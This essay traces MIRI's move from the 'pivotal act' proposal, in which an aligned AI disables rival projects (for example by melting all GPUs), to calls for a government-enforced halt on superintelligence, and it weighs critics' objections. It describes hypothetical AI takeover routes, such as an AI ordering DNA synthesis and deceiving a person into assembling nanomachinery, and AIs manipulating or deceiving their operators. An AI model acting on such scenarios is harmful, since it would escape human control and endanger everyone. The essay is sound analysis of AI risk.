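# From a pivotal act by aligned AI to a government-enforced halt on superintelligence development

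## The problem both remedies were meant to solve

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of AI more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, when it had another name, and is still a researcher there. Nate Soares became executive director in 2015, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and is now its president. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) said its mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact on the world. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

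For a long time the two men and their institute held that one careful AI project would have to use its own AI to stop every other project, a step they called a pivotal act. Since 2023 they have instead asked governments to enforce an international halt. The two proposals are very different, but both respond to the same diagnosis.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the term in their book because people disagree so much about where AGI begins. Superintelligence, often shortened to ASI, is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Alignment is the problem of making an AI reliably pursue what its makers intend.

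Engineers train a modern AI rather than write it line by line. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes how they arrange billions of numbers into repetitive mathematical structures, then let a fairly simple algorithm adjust those numbers over months as it works through trillions of words. The final numbers, called weights, determine how the system behaves, but nobody can look at 500 billion of them and see what behavior they encode.

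Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An AI chip is a processor that does enormous quantities of these operations in parallel; a single Nvidia H100 manages about 10^15 a second, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy one such chip for roughly 300 years. Developers get around this by running many thousands of chips together in one data center. (Large training runs are therefore expensive and physically conspicuous, which the algorithms behind them are not.)

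### The premise

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the institute's longer statement of its position, claims that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. The book is more categorical, saying that everyone on Earth will die if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds it that way.

MIRI limits its claim to current methods, so it leaves open the possibility that people who understood superintelligence well enough could build it safely. Both remedies are attempts to gain time for somebody to learn how. MIRI includes "anywhere on the planet" because it thinks the builder's nationality, motives and distance from the victims make no difference to the result.

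Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to go badly because they think training an AI to succeed at tasks also trains it to pursue goals, which engineers can neither read in its weights nor set precisely. They mean goals in the ordinary sense in which a chess program behaves as if it wants to win. The book compares this to appetite. Evolution favored ancestors who survived and reproduced, and their descendants crave ice cream. An AI with similarly skewed goals might have little use for people, and if it came to a conflict, people would lose to something that thinks thousands of times faster, copies itself in minutes and finds technologies they had not imagined.

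Yudkowsky sketched how fast this might happen in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In his scenario, an AI learns to design proteins with specific chemical functions. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that synthesize them to order, then gets one person, paid or deceived, to mix the vials that arrive. The mixture forms crude molecular machinery, which the AI uses to build better machinery. The whole process takes about a week. He offered this as one imaginable path, not a prediction.

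He had several reasons to expect a sudden jump in ability, the most mathematical of which concerns self-improvement. If each improvement an AI makes to itself triggers 0.9994 further ones on average, the process stops after about 1,700 in total (the sum of a geometric series, 1/(1 − 0.9994)). If each triggers 1.0006, the total grows without limit. So a difference of about a tenth of a percent can determine whether self-improvement stalls or continues indefinitely. This is a good argument that a threshold could exist, but it isn't evidence about which side of it real AI research is on. It also doesn't establish how fast improvement would be, because at 1.0006 the pace depends entirely on how long each round takes.

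Critics have disputed the sudden-takeover picture for as long as Yudkowsky has defended it. The economist Robin Hanson argued against it in a long exchange of blog posts with Yudkowsky, which they republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Kraus, reviewing the newer book, objects that intelligence is not the same as power. He argues that self-replicating microscopic factories might be hard to invent even for a moderately superhuman system, and that by then there could be billions of other capable AI agents, some of them on the human side. He also sees no clear reason to expect a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one so strong that humanity would not survive a mistake with it.

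Commenters on the forum LessWrong made a related complaint about *The Problem*. One critic said that the document effectively relies on a very fast takeoff, meaning a very fast transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. Another estimated that three years of near-human AI beforehand would make a takeover about three times less likely. A defender compared the situation to a city raising a dragon from a hatchling, and argued that the city may learn a great deal about small dragons but still has to be right the first time about one that can defeat its army, whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow. The reply was that a difference between two situations does not by itself make the lessons of one useless in the other, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

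That exchange gets closer to the disagreement than the week-long scenario does. The premise can hold even if takeoff is slow. It requires that what engineers learn from AIs they can safely control will probably not work on the first AI they can't, and that nobody will be able to repair the failure afterwards. Skeptics dispute both claims, and there is no safe way to test either decisively.

### Why one careful project is not enough

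Suppose the premise is right and a laboratory believes it. The laboratory can refuse to build a superintelligence, or can go slowly and spend heavily on alignment, but its rivals carry on.

In arguments about AI, people around MIRI usually use "acute risk period" to mean the time during which some project could build an uncontrolled superintelligence and nothing reliably prevents it. LessWrong's brief wiki entry *Acute Risk Period* defines the term more broadly, as the part of human history in which it is possible to destroy all of civilization, whether by nuclear war or by an AGI that rapidly outgrows everyone else. On MIRI's view, humanity should end the danger first and then take its time settling its long-run future, because hasty decisions may lock in mistakes.

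Suppose, for illustration, that ten projects each have an independent 1% chance per year of producing an uncontrolled superintelligence. The probability that none has done so after twenty years is 0.99^200, or about 13%. If one project quits for good at the start, the probability rises to 0.99^180, or about 16%. Even if nine quit, the last would still carry an 18% chance of catastrophe over the same twenty years. Restraint by a few projects helps a little, but safety requires the combined yearly risk from all projects to fall to almost nothing and stay there.

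Yudkowsky thinks that one project's withdrawal achieves almost nothing, because another soon replaces it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to close his laboratory, Google would replace him. If Google's founders shut down all its AI research, the researchers would take jobs at other companies. If a government ruined one AI company, competitors would buy its chips, and Nvidia would go on selling all the chips it could make. He argues that stopping 5% of AI research would delay extinction slightly rather than save 5% of the victims.

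The replacement argument is stronger for chips, where buyers are already waiting, than for knowledge. Yudkowsky asserts that no single researcher holds an indispensable piece of the puzzle and that someone else would find a different piece a few months later. This is plausible in a crowded field, but he does not demonstrate it. Even "slightly later" would matter to anyone who believes that alignment research would use the extra time well, though Yudkowsky mostly does not.

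A city or country that banned data centers would be no safer either. In the same essay's example, data centers that were legal only in Iceland could take AI the rest of the way to superintelligence. He contrasts this with a campaign against a coal-fired power plant, where closing one plant leaves a little less carbon dioxide in the air whatever the neighbors do. With superintelligence, partial success achieves almost nothing, so the practical question is how many people have to cooperate before a remedy works at all.

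### One group, a majority, or everyone

Yudkowsky had asked that question in general form in the 2008 chapter, where he sorted strategies for reducing risk by the cooperation they need.

A unanimous strategy is one that a single defector or small group can catastrophically defeat. He called such strategies "unworkable" and noted that people propose them anyway. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as legislators, voters, or countries in the United Nations, to act in a particular way. He thought this was sometimes possible for people with decades to spend on it, but warned that history books focus on the movements that succeeded and leave out the far larger number that came to nothing. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a specific task. He wrote that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but vastly easier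 than pushing through a global political change.

So far this is a preference for the easier job. But the chapter has a second step: nobody gets to choose freely among the three, because the facts about AI decide which of them can work. Two facts matter most, namely how much harm a single bad AI can do and how much protection a good one can give. (Yudkowsky's term at the time for a good one was "Friendly AI", close to what people now call aligned AI.)

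If the first powerful AI cannot do catastrophic damage alone, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect humanity from a few hostile ones, a majoritarian strategy is enough. A legislature could require researchers to report how they keep their systems Friendly and penalize those whose AIs cause harm. Some researchers would still fail, but the Friendly majority of AIs would contain the damage. If instead one Friendly AI, together with human institutions, could hold off any number of hostile ones, a local strategy would work and even be easy, provided the alignment problem can be solved at all.

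Yudkowsky doubted that the world was so forgiving. He expected a first-mover effect, in which the future depends mainly on the character of whichever mind first crosses some threshold of ability. He assumed that the first AI past the threshold could wipe out humanity if it was hostile, and that if it was Friendly it could prevent a hostile AI from coming into existence or from doing harm. In one of his examples, two AIs are in a close race, and the leader solves protein folding three days ahead and reaches nanotechnology (manufacture at the scale of molecules) six hours ahead. It can then disable its rival's research. In another, the first AI to take over the computing power of the internet uses economic dominance, blackmail or covert action to halt or slow every other project. These examples outline the pivotal act years before the proposal took its later form.

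There is also a hopeless case, in which one AI could destroy humanity despite all Friendly AIs, and no AI could stop human researchers from building one system after another. Only unanimous restraint would then prevent disaster. Yudkowsky compared this situation to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs will turn up if the dealing continues. He thought this balance of abilities was unlikely.

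That left what he called the "difficult local scenario", in which the first AI must be Friendly. He said he had no precise theory, but he thought sharp jumps in intelligence were most likely, and that if none came it should be possible to switch to making a majority of AIs Friendly. The case for preparing this way rested partly on an asymmetry between errors. Just as a bridge built for trucks also carries cars, alignment work that can withstand a sudden jump should also work in a gradual world, whereas a plan for gradual growth fails completely if a first mover appears. He acknowledged that this choice requires one group to solve an extremely difficult technical problem on the first try, before anybody else builds an AI to a lower standard. The asymmetry is also less clear-cut than the bridge comparison implies, because years spent preparing for the local case are not spent building the political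 movement that a majoritarian strategy needs, and by his own account such a movement takes decades.

The chapter is in tension with the halt Yudkowsky was asking for fifteen years later. In it, he wrote that speeding up a good technology is a local strategy and slowing a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy, but that halting a technology tends to require "an impossible unanimous strategy".

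He and MIRI still hold part of the old judgment. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on AI governance calls for a lasting, global and enforceable moratorium, because a ban with even one gap fails. But enforcement removes the need for everyone's consent. If a coalition of powerful states can find a forbidden data center and shut it down, whether or not its owners ever agreed to the ban, a lone defector no longer defeats the plan. The plan then needs the consent of only enough great powers to compel the rest, which is still an enormous demand but no longer the one he had called impossible. A halt therefore depends on whether a coalition can form and then detect and stop everybody outside it, rather than on whether one group can align a very powerful AI at the first attempt, as a pivotal act does.

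| Date | Remedy | Who has to act | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2008 in outline; later under the name "pivotal act" | An aligned AI ends the danger from all other AGI projects | One AI project | One group's |
| March 2023 | Yudkowsky's call in *TIME* magazine to shut down large training runs, with airstrikes on rogue data centers as a last resort | Governments | A coalition strong enough to enforce the ban on everyone |
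| November 2025 | Example treaty from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which would put AI chips under international supervision | States that sign, acting together | A coalition strong enough to enforce the treaty on non-members too |

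## What a pivotal act is, and the argument for one

Yudkowsky wrote up the term in 2015 in *Pivotal act*, one of his reference articles on alignment for the website Arbital. The article now defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The billion-year standard excludes a cure for cancer, which would save millions of lives a year but leave humanity facing the same danger from AI. It also excludes proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open problem in mathematics) and making a billion dollars on the stock market.

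The article explains what remains by reusing the deck of cards from Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter. The aces now stand for superintelligences, red for good ones and black for bad ones. A card that raised the share of red among the remaining aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. A card that slowed the dealing by 1% would not be, nor would one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51%, even if it was welcome. A joker that kept every ace from appearing would have an enormous effect, though not necessarily a good one.

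The article's list of possible pivotal acts includes making some people far more intelligent than anyone alive today, which might not require AI. It also includes an AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, even if only temporarily, while causing an acceptable amount of damage. The entry closest to the halt Yudkowsky later proposed is a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies, which he classed as a borderline case.

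### A guarded term

Yudkowsky called "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning that he expected people to stretch it and asked them not to. He wanted a term that researchers could not use to justify work with only a slight, indirect effect on AI risk. For example, an applicant for an AI safety grant might want to write a paper on robotic trucks and unemployment because they know how to finish it. They could argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries are more likely to race for AI. Even if every link is real, growth and international goodwill have many other causes, and one paper on trucking will hardly change either.

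By his test, an act is pivotal if it produces something that would not otherwise exist, rather than adding a little to a large pool. He imagined an AI that can build molecular machinery but has no detailed understanding of human minds. Its operators have it scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, so a century of thought takes less than four days. This act is pivotal because the researchers would no longer be in a race with the rest of the world, though they might still fail to solve alignment.

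Until November 2021, "pivotal" also covered disasters. An AI taking over the universe counted as a pivotal event because it decided the outcome as much as a rescue would. This caused confusion when people asked how hard the easiest pivotal act was, because the answer depended on whether they counted destroying the world, which is probably much easier than saving it. With Yudkowsky's agreement, an editor restricted "pivotal act" to good outcomes, moved the bad ones under "existential catastrophe", and used "astronomically significant event" for both. Older texts use "pivotal" in the broader sense.

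People have since stretched the term, as he feared, to cover any large good deed or anything that would delay AGI by a few years. A delay doesn't qualify unless someone can use the time, because otherwise it only postpones the same problem. Six extra years would be pivotal, for example, if a plan existed that needed six years to work.

MIRI's strategic argument uses a narrower sense than Arbital's definition: an act that ends the acute risk period.

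### Melting the GPUs

In the standard example, an AI builds microscopic machines that can copy themselves and operate in the open air, and uses them only to melt all GPUs (graphics processing units), which are AI chips such as the H100. Yudkowsky gave this example in September 2021, in a Discord conversation with Richard Ngo that Soares moderated. Ngo, an AI researcher, was more hopeful about alignment than Yudkowsky and wanted to find out why they differed.

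The AI would have to design the machines to multiply, spread over the Earth, and recognize a GPU wherever it was. The machines would have to destroy the GPUs without harming people or anything else, and do nothing more. The Earth's surface is a very complicated environment for such machines, and Yudkowsky said aligning an AI for the job would take "tons and tons" of work.

For that reason he doesn't propose it. He said he had in mind a different act that would be easier to align, but he did not name it. He believed that every act strong enough to work lay outside the Overton window, the range of policies people can advocate without losing their standing. The example of melting the GPUs let him discuss how much power was necessary and truthfully tell anyone who was appalled that he didn't plan to do it. He later called the example a mild overestimate of the power required, in the version of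 his essay *AGI Ruin* on MIRI's website.

The GPU example can be used to test alignment proposals by asking whether a method could align a system capable of shutting down every GPU in the world. But outsiders can't check whether the easier act would work, or how much easier it is, so anyone who finds the GPU plan hopeless has to take it on trust that a better one exists.

### The argument in four premises

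Yudkowsky has asked readers not to present any one line of his reasoning as the main one, because he chooses his arguments to suit whoever is asking. The case for a pivotal act is spread over MIRI's strategy statements of 2017, the dialogue with Ngo, and the essay *AGI Ruin*, which he published in June 2022. Put in order, it runs:

1. Several projects will reach a dangerous level of capability within a short time of one another.
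2. Voluntary restraint will not stop all of them from going further.
3. An AI built for one limited task is easier to align than an AI trusted with the world.
4. Only an AI with a dangerous level of capability can carry out a task large enough to stop the other projects.

The first careful project to reach that level should therefore align an AI for one such task, use it to stop the other projects, and then take its time.

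To support the first premise, Yudkowsky told Ngo that in the best case only a very few groups would have AGI at first, for three months to two years. After that, too many would have code that could destroy the world if somebody ran it with enough computing power. In the 2022 essay he estimated that five more actors would have this capability two years after the leader, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms.

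He didn't derive either figure, but the argument doesn't depend on their being exact. It requires the leader's head start to be shorter than the time it takes to learn how to build a superintelligence safely. A ten-year lead would still be too short if the learning takes thirty years, but two years might be enough if a competent team could do it in eighteen months.

Under the second premise, the large actors might all hold back. MIRI's copy of the essay describes this as a delay, because progress in hardware and software steadily reduces what a smaller actor needs. Suppose a dangerous training run costs $10 billion and the cost halves every year. After ten years it costs about $10 million, and an agreement among the handful of companies that could once afford it no longer covers everyone who can. Yudkowsky allowed one exception to this time limit, a complete halt to progress in both hardware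 and software across the whole Earth, which is close to what MIRI began seeking from governments in 2023.

Ngo suggested that if someone could monitor every potential AGI project well enough, the United States and China might work on a joint project without each fearing that the other was racing in secret. Yudkowsky replied that, judging by how countries have behaved, monitoring strict enough to work was politically impossible, and that anything weaker would fail once the know-how spread. He added that if such monitoring were possible, it could be done now, without AI, but he asked people not to try because he thought it would backfire badly.

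This is a claim about governments, and the conversation contains little evidence for it. Ngo expected that they disagreed about geopolitics, but he thought they both had more to offer on how minds work, so they moved on. The claim therefore got only a few lines in a discussion that lasted many hours, although the choice between a pivotal act and a political remedy depends on it.

The third premise was already part of the 2017 strategy, in which MIRI reasoned backwards from the future it wanted. That future required a stable period in which people could improve their judgment and solve alignment for fully autonomous AI, and reaching the stable period required ending the acute risk period. The AI that ended the acute risk period would need to do only that one job, and would not need to understand everything humans value.

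Readers' questions under a follow-up post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, preserve some of the original wording. MIRI thought a number of plausible future technologies could end the acute risk period. It also thought other, less likely paths to a good outcome deserved some of the world's resources, so its plan was a best guess, and MIRI didn't claim it was the only way. One reader asked which technologies and paths MIRI meant, and could not tell how a "minimal aligned AGI" differed from a "task AGI", two terms MIRI used for the limited systems it had in mind.

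A limited system is probably easier to align. Its makers can try to keep it from thinking about anything the job doesn't require. Yudkowsky guessed that the first workable solution would be 98% this kind of avoidance and 2% letting the AI think about one dangerous subject without producing a plan that kills everybody. They can also limit how much the system attends to at once, raise that limit slowly, and stop raising it as soon as the system can do the job. He listed these as obvious precautions but didn't think that they made the attempt safe, even together.

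Aiming for a single task also lowers the standard for success. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He wrote this to show that his pessimism didn't come from demanding perfection, and how far he thought the field was from anything better than near-certain extinction, not to recommend those odds.

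Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on a careful project being the first to build a powerful enough AI and managing to align it. Yudkowsky was describing what would have to happen for humanity to survive, and he thought it probably wouldn't happen. In the dialogue he said alignment was on course to fall well short, but he objected whenever Ngo's summaries made failure sound inevitable.

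### Why there would be no weak pivotal act

The third and fourth premises are in tension. A project wants the least capable AI that will do the job, and hopes that this AI will be too weak to hurt anybody. A task that such an AI could perform would be a weak pivotal act. Yudkowsky holds that no task meets the three conditions this requires: the AI is harmless even if its makers have failed to align it, the act prevents every other project from destroying the world, and people can't already do it without AI.

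Safety alone is an easy condition to meet. Yudkowsky pointed out that a sponge is very safe, and so is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. He complained that many safety proposals describe a system like the rock without saying what anyone would do with it. He argued that building such a system would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory, whose leaders he thought contemptuous of safety concerns, from destroying the world six months later.

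His argument for the general claim starts from the premise that the people who have to be stopped don't want to be, and are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. If human-level ability were enough to stop them, somebody could do it today. So the AI has to find a way to beat other people in the real world that people could not have found themselves. Its makers are people too, and have no special protection against a system that can do this.

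One reply is to train the AI to be good at the task and bad at everything else. Yudkowsky compares this to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. An engineer might train it to refuse to drive a blue car, but what it has learned about steering and braking works for both. He thinks the skills for reshaping the world in a way the AI's makers want would carry over about as well to reshaping it in a way they don't.

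Training makes the problem worse. Developers usually make an AI skilled by letting it fail an enormous number of times. They couldn't let it fail a million times at building nanotechnology, and people would notice before it had failed a thousand times at burning all the world's GPUs. The AI would therefore have to succeed at something very unlike what it had practiced. Yudkowsky thinks a system whose abilities extend that far beyond its training is already dangerous.

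Ngo asked whether an AI might be safer if it only wrote plans and left people to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this might help slightly, but that most of the danger was in the plan. After the second session, Soares illustrated the point with a hypothetical plan for founding a company that works almost every time, whoever follows it and whatever goes wrong. Such a plan must include ways to notice and correct for trouble, including ways to find and press on competitors' weak points. A plan that could reliably change the course of history would contain far more of this. Its makers would want it to overcome every obstacle except their own attempts to stop or redirect it, which Soares thought was a very unnatural thing to ask for.

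The argument has a gap, because an AI that can do something people can't is not necessarily dangerous. Chess programs beat every human player and are not dangerous. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, solved a problem that some of Yudkowsky's critics had doubted even a superintelligence could solve. It did so without anything like general intelligence. Yudkowsky admitted to Ngo that he could not have predicted this in 2008.

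Yudkowsky also said that if designing molecular machines turned out to be the same sort of problem as predicting protein shapes, a successor to AlphaFold might do it about as safely, and a pivotal act would then need no dangerous AI. He didn't believe the problems were that similar, because he thought the design work involved different kinds of thinking, but he recognized that the answer could matter a lot. Asked whether an AI could be superhuman at nanotechnology and still no good at manipulating people, he answered "Perhaps, but not by default".

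The claim rests on a forecast about which methods will work first, and on the fact that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and not found one. The forecast has some support, since general training has produced broad abilities more often than many people expected. The failed search is harder to weigh, because if every serious candidate is as unmentionable as Yudkowsky thinks, few will appear in public discussion and outsiders can't tell how thorough the search has been.

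### Four candidates

Any proposed act has to be judged on whether it would stop the next project and how capable the AI would have to be. The dialogue and the essays discuss four proposals, which fail for different reasons.

Proving theorems is the least demanding task for the AI. Arbital describes a system that can only output formal proofs of theorems its operators chose beforehand. A simple program checks each proof and then deletes it, so the operators learn only that the theorem is provable, and the AI has almost no means of influencing them. Yudkowsky conceded that such a system might far surpass human mathematicians without pursuing goals in the outside world, especially if a separate search procedure steered its work. But nobody knows of a theorem whose provability would stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Better mathematics would help alignment research a little, but only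 in the way that the trucking paper would help world peace. Yudkowsky said that if somebody found such a theorem, he would drop everything else to work on this approach, even though he didn't yet know how to build the prover safely.

Persuading the public could stop the next project, if it worked well enough. The essay's weak version is to have GPT-4 post scientifically literate arguments about everything on Twitter, which Yudkowsky thought would be "cool" but would stop nobody. Ngo suggested a stronger version, in which an AI supplies arguments, demonstrations or proofs alarming enough to make the world's most important decision-makers restrict AI progress. Yudkowsky equated this with superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst thing to try to align, because the AI would have to be an expert in the same skill it would need to deceive its operators.

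That reply addresses only part of Ngo's suggestion. A demonstration can frighten people because of what it shows, so an AI of modest ability might take part in one without being good at persuasion. Yudkowsky can still answer that frightened leaders may do the wrong thing, or nothing, but that is a problem with how governments respond to evidence, and a more capable AI wouldn't obviously solve it.

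The two men argued longest about alignment research, which Ngo proposed as a pivotal act in its own right. He argued that people and AIs acquire their abilities differently. Evolution shaped humans to survive and compete, and they became able to do science only by accident. Developers can train an AI on science directly. They could give it tasks that last a few hours or days, so that it never learns to pursue goals over months. Such an AI might become much better than people at research before it was any good at seizing power.

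Yudkowsky answered that humans can build nuclear reactors, which evolution never rewarded, because the abilities it did reward, such as chipping flint and outwitting each other, turned out to be general. He thought an AI specialized in alignment research was especially unlikely to be harmless, since it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He considered both tasks more dangerous than engineering nanosystems. When Ngo imagined an AI that devoted 99% of its effort to the problem and 1% to manipulating the people who would use its answer, Yudkowsky replied that for a system designing nanotechnology, 1% would be lethal.

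Ngo's plan requires AI to be able to make a decisive difference to alignment research before an unaligned AI could take over, with enough time in between to do the work. Yudkowsky thinks AI will be able to take over first, or that the two levels of ability are practically the same. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, returned to this point with Yudkowsky in an exchange that began that November. Shah argued that measures like Ngo's needn't work forever. They only had to raise the level of ability at which an unaligned AI could take over far enough for somebody to use the AI first. He expected AI to improve gradually, as shallow rules of thumb became less shallow, and took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change. Yudkowsky dismissed a safely weak AI that does alignment research as "nonwet water". He was assuming that usefulness and danger can't be separated, which Shah was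 questioning.

Even if Ngo and Shah are right about the order, the research still has to stop the next project, and publishing a method for aligning AI doesn't force anyone to use it. The research would be enough on its own if the method were so cheap and effective that every developer adopted it, or if it arrived in time for one project to align a much stronger AI and perform some other pivotal act. Yudkowsky thought that a project able to align an AI for alignment research should use its skill on an easier act first. The fifty fast-running researchers are one such act. People do the research, and the AI that scans their brains never has to understand minds or design other AIs. But that AI must be able to build molecular machinery, which returns the project to a dangerous level of capability.

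Disabling chips directly stops the next project, whether or not its owners agree. If the machines melted every GPU once and then stopped working, the world would gain only the time manufacturers took to make new ones. To end the acute risk period, the machines would have to keep running and disable new chips, or their makers would have to use the delay to do something more lasting. This requires a very capable AI, one that can master an engineering field that doesn't yet exist and apply it correctly across the whole planet at the first attempt.

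Much of that difficulty comes from acting without anyone's permission. Microscopic machines would have to search the planet for the chips because the owners would not hand them over and no government would force them to. If enough governments wanted the chips disabled, inspectors with sales records and police support could disable a great many of them without AI. In 2021, Yudkowsky thought too few governments would ever want this.

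## Objections to pivotal acts, and the replies

The most detailed public criticism of pivotal acts appeared between April and June 2022. Most of the critics were AI researchers who agreed with proponents that an unaligned AGI could kill everyone but disagreed about what a careful laboratory should do.

### Harm done by the plan itself

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argued in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) that preparing for a pivotal act does harm even if the act is never performed. His argument concerned any institution that aims to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. By "force" he meant violating private property or the norms of public communication, or threatening to. Such an institution might hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data, send out tiny robots to wreck their hardware, have an AI generate media campaigns until the law closed them down,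 or demonstrate some frightening ability and use it to bargain.

Such an institution has to hire people who can accept treating the rest of the world as an adversary. Critch expected other organizations to notice this and refuse to cooperate. He also expected distrust inside the institution, because as the staff grew they would know each other less well, and a newcomer with ordinary opinions might seem likely to defect from the plan. If the team ever controlled a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut the team down or defend themselves. In a second post that June, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he warned that developers who would violate other people's boundaries for the greater good might also leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against their employer.

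Staff change jobs, so rivals would hear of the plan. They would then fear for their property and even their physical safety, since an attack on hardware can go wrong and hurt people. Critch thought this fear would make them more desperate to finish first.

The worse it is to lose a race, the more attractive it becomes to take risks to win, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a rival laboratory assigns a value of 1 to winning, 0 to a catastrophe, and *v* to losing. If it works carefully, there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, and it wins half of the remaining cases, which is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*). If it cuts corners, the chance of catastrophe rises to 25%, but it wins 70% of the remaining cases, which is worth 0.75 × (0.7 + 0.3*v*). Careful work is better whenever *v* is above one third. A laboratory that expects the winner to leave it alone might put *v* at 0.8 and stay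 careful. If it expects the winner to destroy its machines, it might put *v* at 0.2, and then cutting corners is slightly better, at 0.57 against 0.54.

One defender of pivotal acts replied that people who care about humanity's future should be equally happy whichever of them succeeds first, so they have no reason to race. In the calculation, this means *v* should stay high. That holds only if each laboratory trusts the others' engineering as well as their motives. Yudkowsky thinks that most attempts to align a powerful AI will fail, so a laboratory that agrees with him should greatly fear an attempt by even a well-meaning rival.

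Another reply, from a commenter under Critch's second post, was that the laboratory's attitude hardly mattered, because once it had an aligned AGI it would ask the AGI what to do. The AGI would talk the laboratory out of a mistaken pivotal act or into a necessary one. This assumes that the AGI would be a wise general adviser. The limited system MIRI proposed would know too little about people to judge whether an attack on the world's computers was politically wise. The reply also doesn't cover the years before the AGI exists, when most of the harm Critch described would occur.

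Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, was more worried about people not discussing pivotal acts. He thought disaster more likely if a project rushed into one at the last minute because nobody had felt able to discuss it beforehand. He asked readers to suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act. He argued that making the subject shameful would then slightly improve the odds in the 90% of cases where no pivotal act is needed, but give up on the other 10%.

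Bensinger makes a good case for studying pivotal acts in public, but a weaker one for a laboratory adopting the plan, which is what Critch mainly opposed. Another commenter noted that even advocating pivotal acts in public makes the people who decide how AGI gets built less likely to trust the community doing it. Critch predicted how a laboratory with such a plan would behave, but gave no example of one that had behaved that way. He wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to hold the philosophy he was criticizing.

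### Whether one laboratory has to do it

Critch had heard one argument for pivotal acts from dozens of people. They argued that AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it with great care, and that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. They concluded that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Some of them were joking when they talked about melting chip factories, but at least a dozen turned out to be serious when Critch pressed them.

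Critch accepted both premises, but wanted to change "if the group lets other projects continue" to "if the world lets them". With that change, the conclusion no longer follows. Somebody has to stop the other projects, but it doesn't have to be the first group, and nobody needs to use AGI to do it. He expected a company to develop other surprising abilities on the way to AGI. The company could show these to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible, and the outsiders could help bring in regulation. He thought people who missed this option were assuming that technologists have to do everything themselves.

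A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good systematically, denied that this was a fallacy. The commenter wrote that people who favor pivotal acts have considered asking the United Nations but don't believe it would listen, and that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." Another commenter suspected that this pessimism came partly from the libertarian background of some of the field's founders, and wondered whether governments were as slow and incompetent as those founders assumed.

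The first commenter was right about the logic. Adding the premise that institutions won't act in time makes the argument for the conclusion much stronger, but that premise is a political claim and needs its own evidence.

A third commenter suggested that a plan can make up for less political ability with more technical ability, and vice versa. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no allies, and someone who already ruled the world would need no special technology, but everyone else needs some of both. Critch liked this suggestion because he thought people had been treating the question as a choice between two extremes.

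One reader went further and questioned whether anyone had to stop the other projects. A safe AI that came first might protect people by developing vaccines against engineered viruses, threatening to shut down any AI that attacked, or helping rivals reach agreements. But the reader later recognized that caution takes time, so less careful projects might overtake the safe one.

Critch thought humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as an AGI escaping onto the internet or an irresponsible country building one unsafely. His candidate was a non-nuclear device that disables electronics with a burst of energy called an electromagnetic pulse, and would do less damage to everything else than a bomb. He objected only to AGI developers planning it. One skeptic on LessWrong called the idea obviously impossible in real life and invited him to start with something much simpler,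 such as a ban on gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous to study them.

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch called his alternative a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions each contribute part of a change large enough to put humanity on a safe path. Such a change is a pivotal outcome, and if one institution brings it about alone, that is a pivotal act. His example was an "AI immune system" that would make the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, much more secure and use a network of pulse emitters to disable any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. Some companies might design the emitters, and different states might install them on their own territory.

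He asked readers to assume for the sake of argument that this would make the world safe, and admitted that the idea needed many more details. He was interested in how the change would come about. He argued that a process can change the world piece by piece rather than all at once, and that each participant causes less alarm. He conceded that such a process would require enormous coordination, and did not predict that humanity would manage it.

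Yudkowsky asked Critch to describe the world dictatorship that would run the emitters. He asked how it would monitor every computer and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He also asked whether drones would kill the political leaders who stood in the way, and who would control the drones. Yudkowsky explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary". He argued that a vague proposal sounds less frightening than a specific one, so nobody could tell whether Critch's was really gentler until Critch made it specific.

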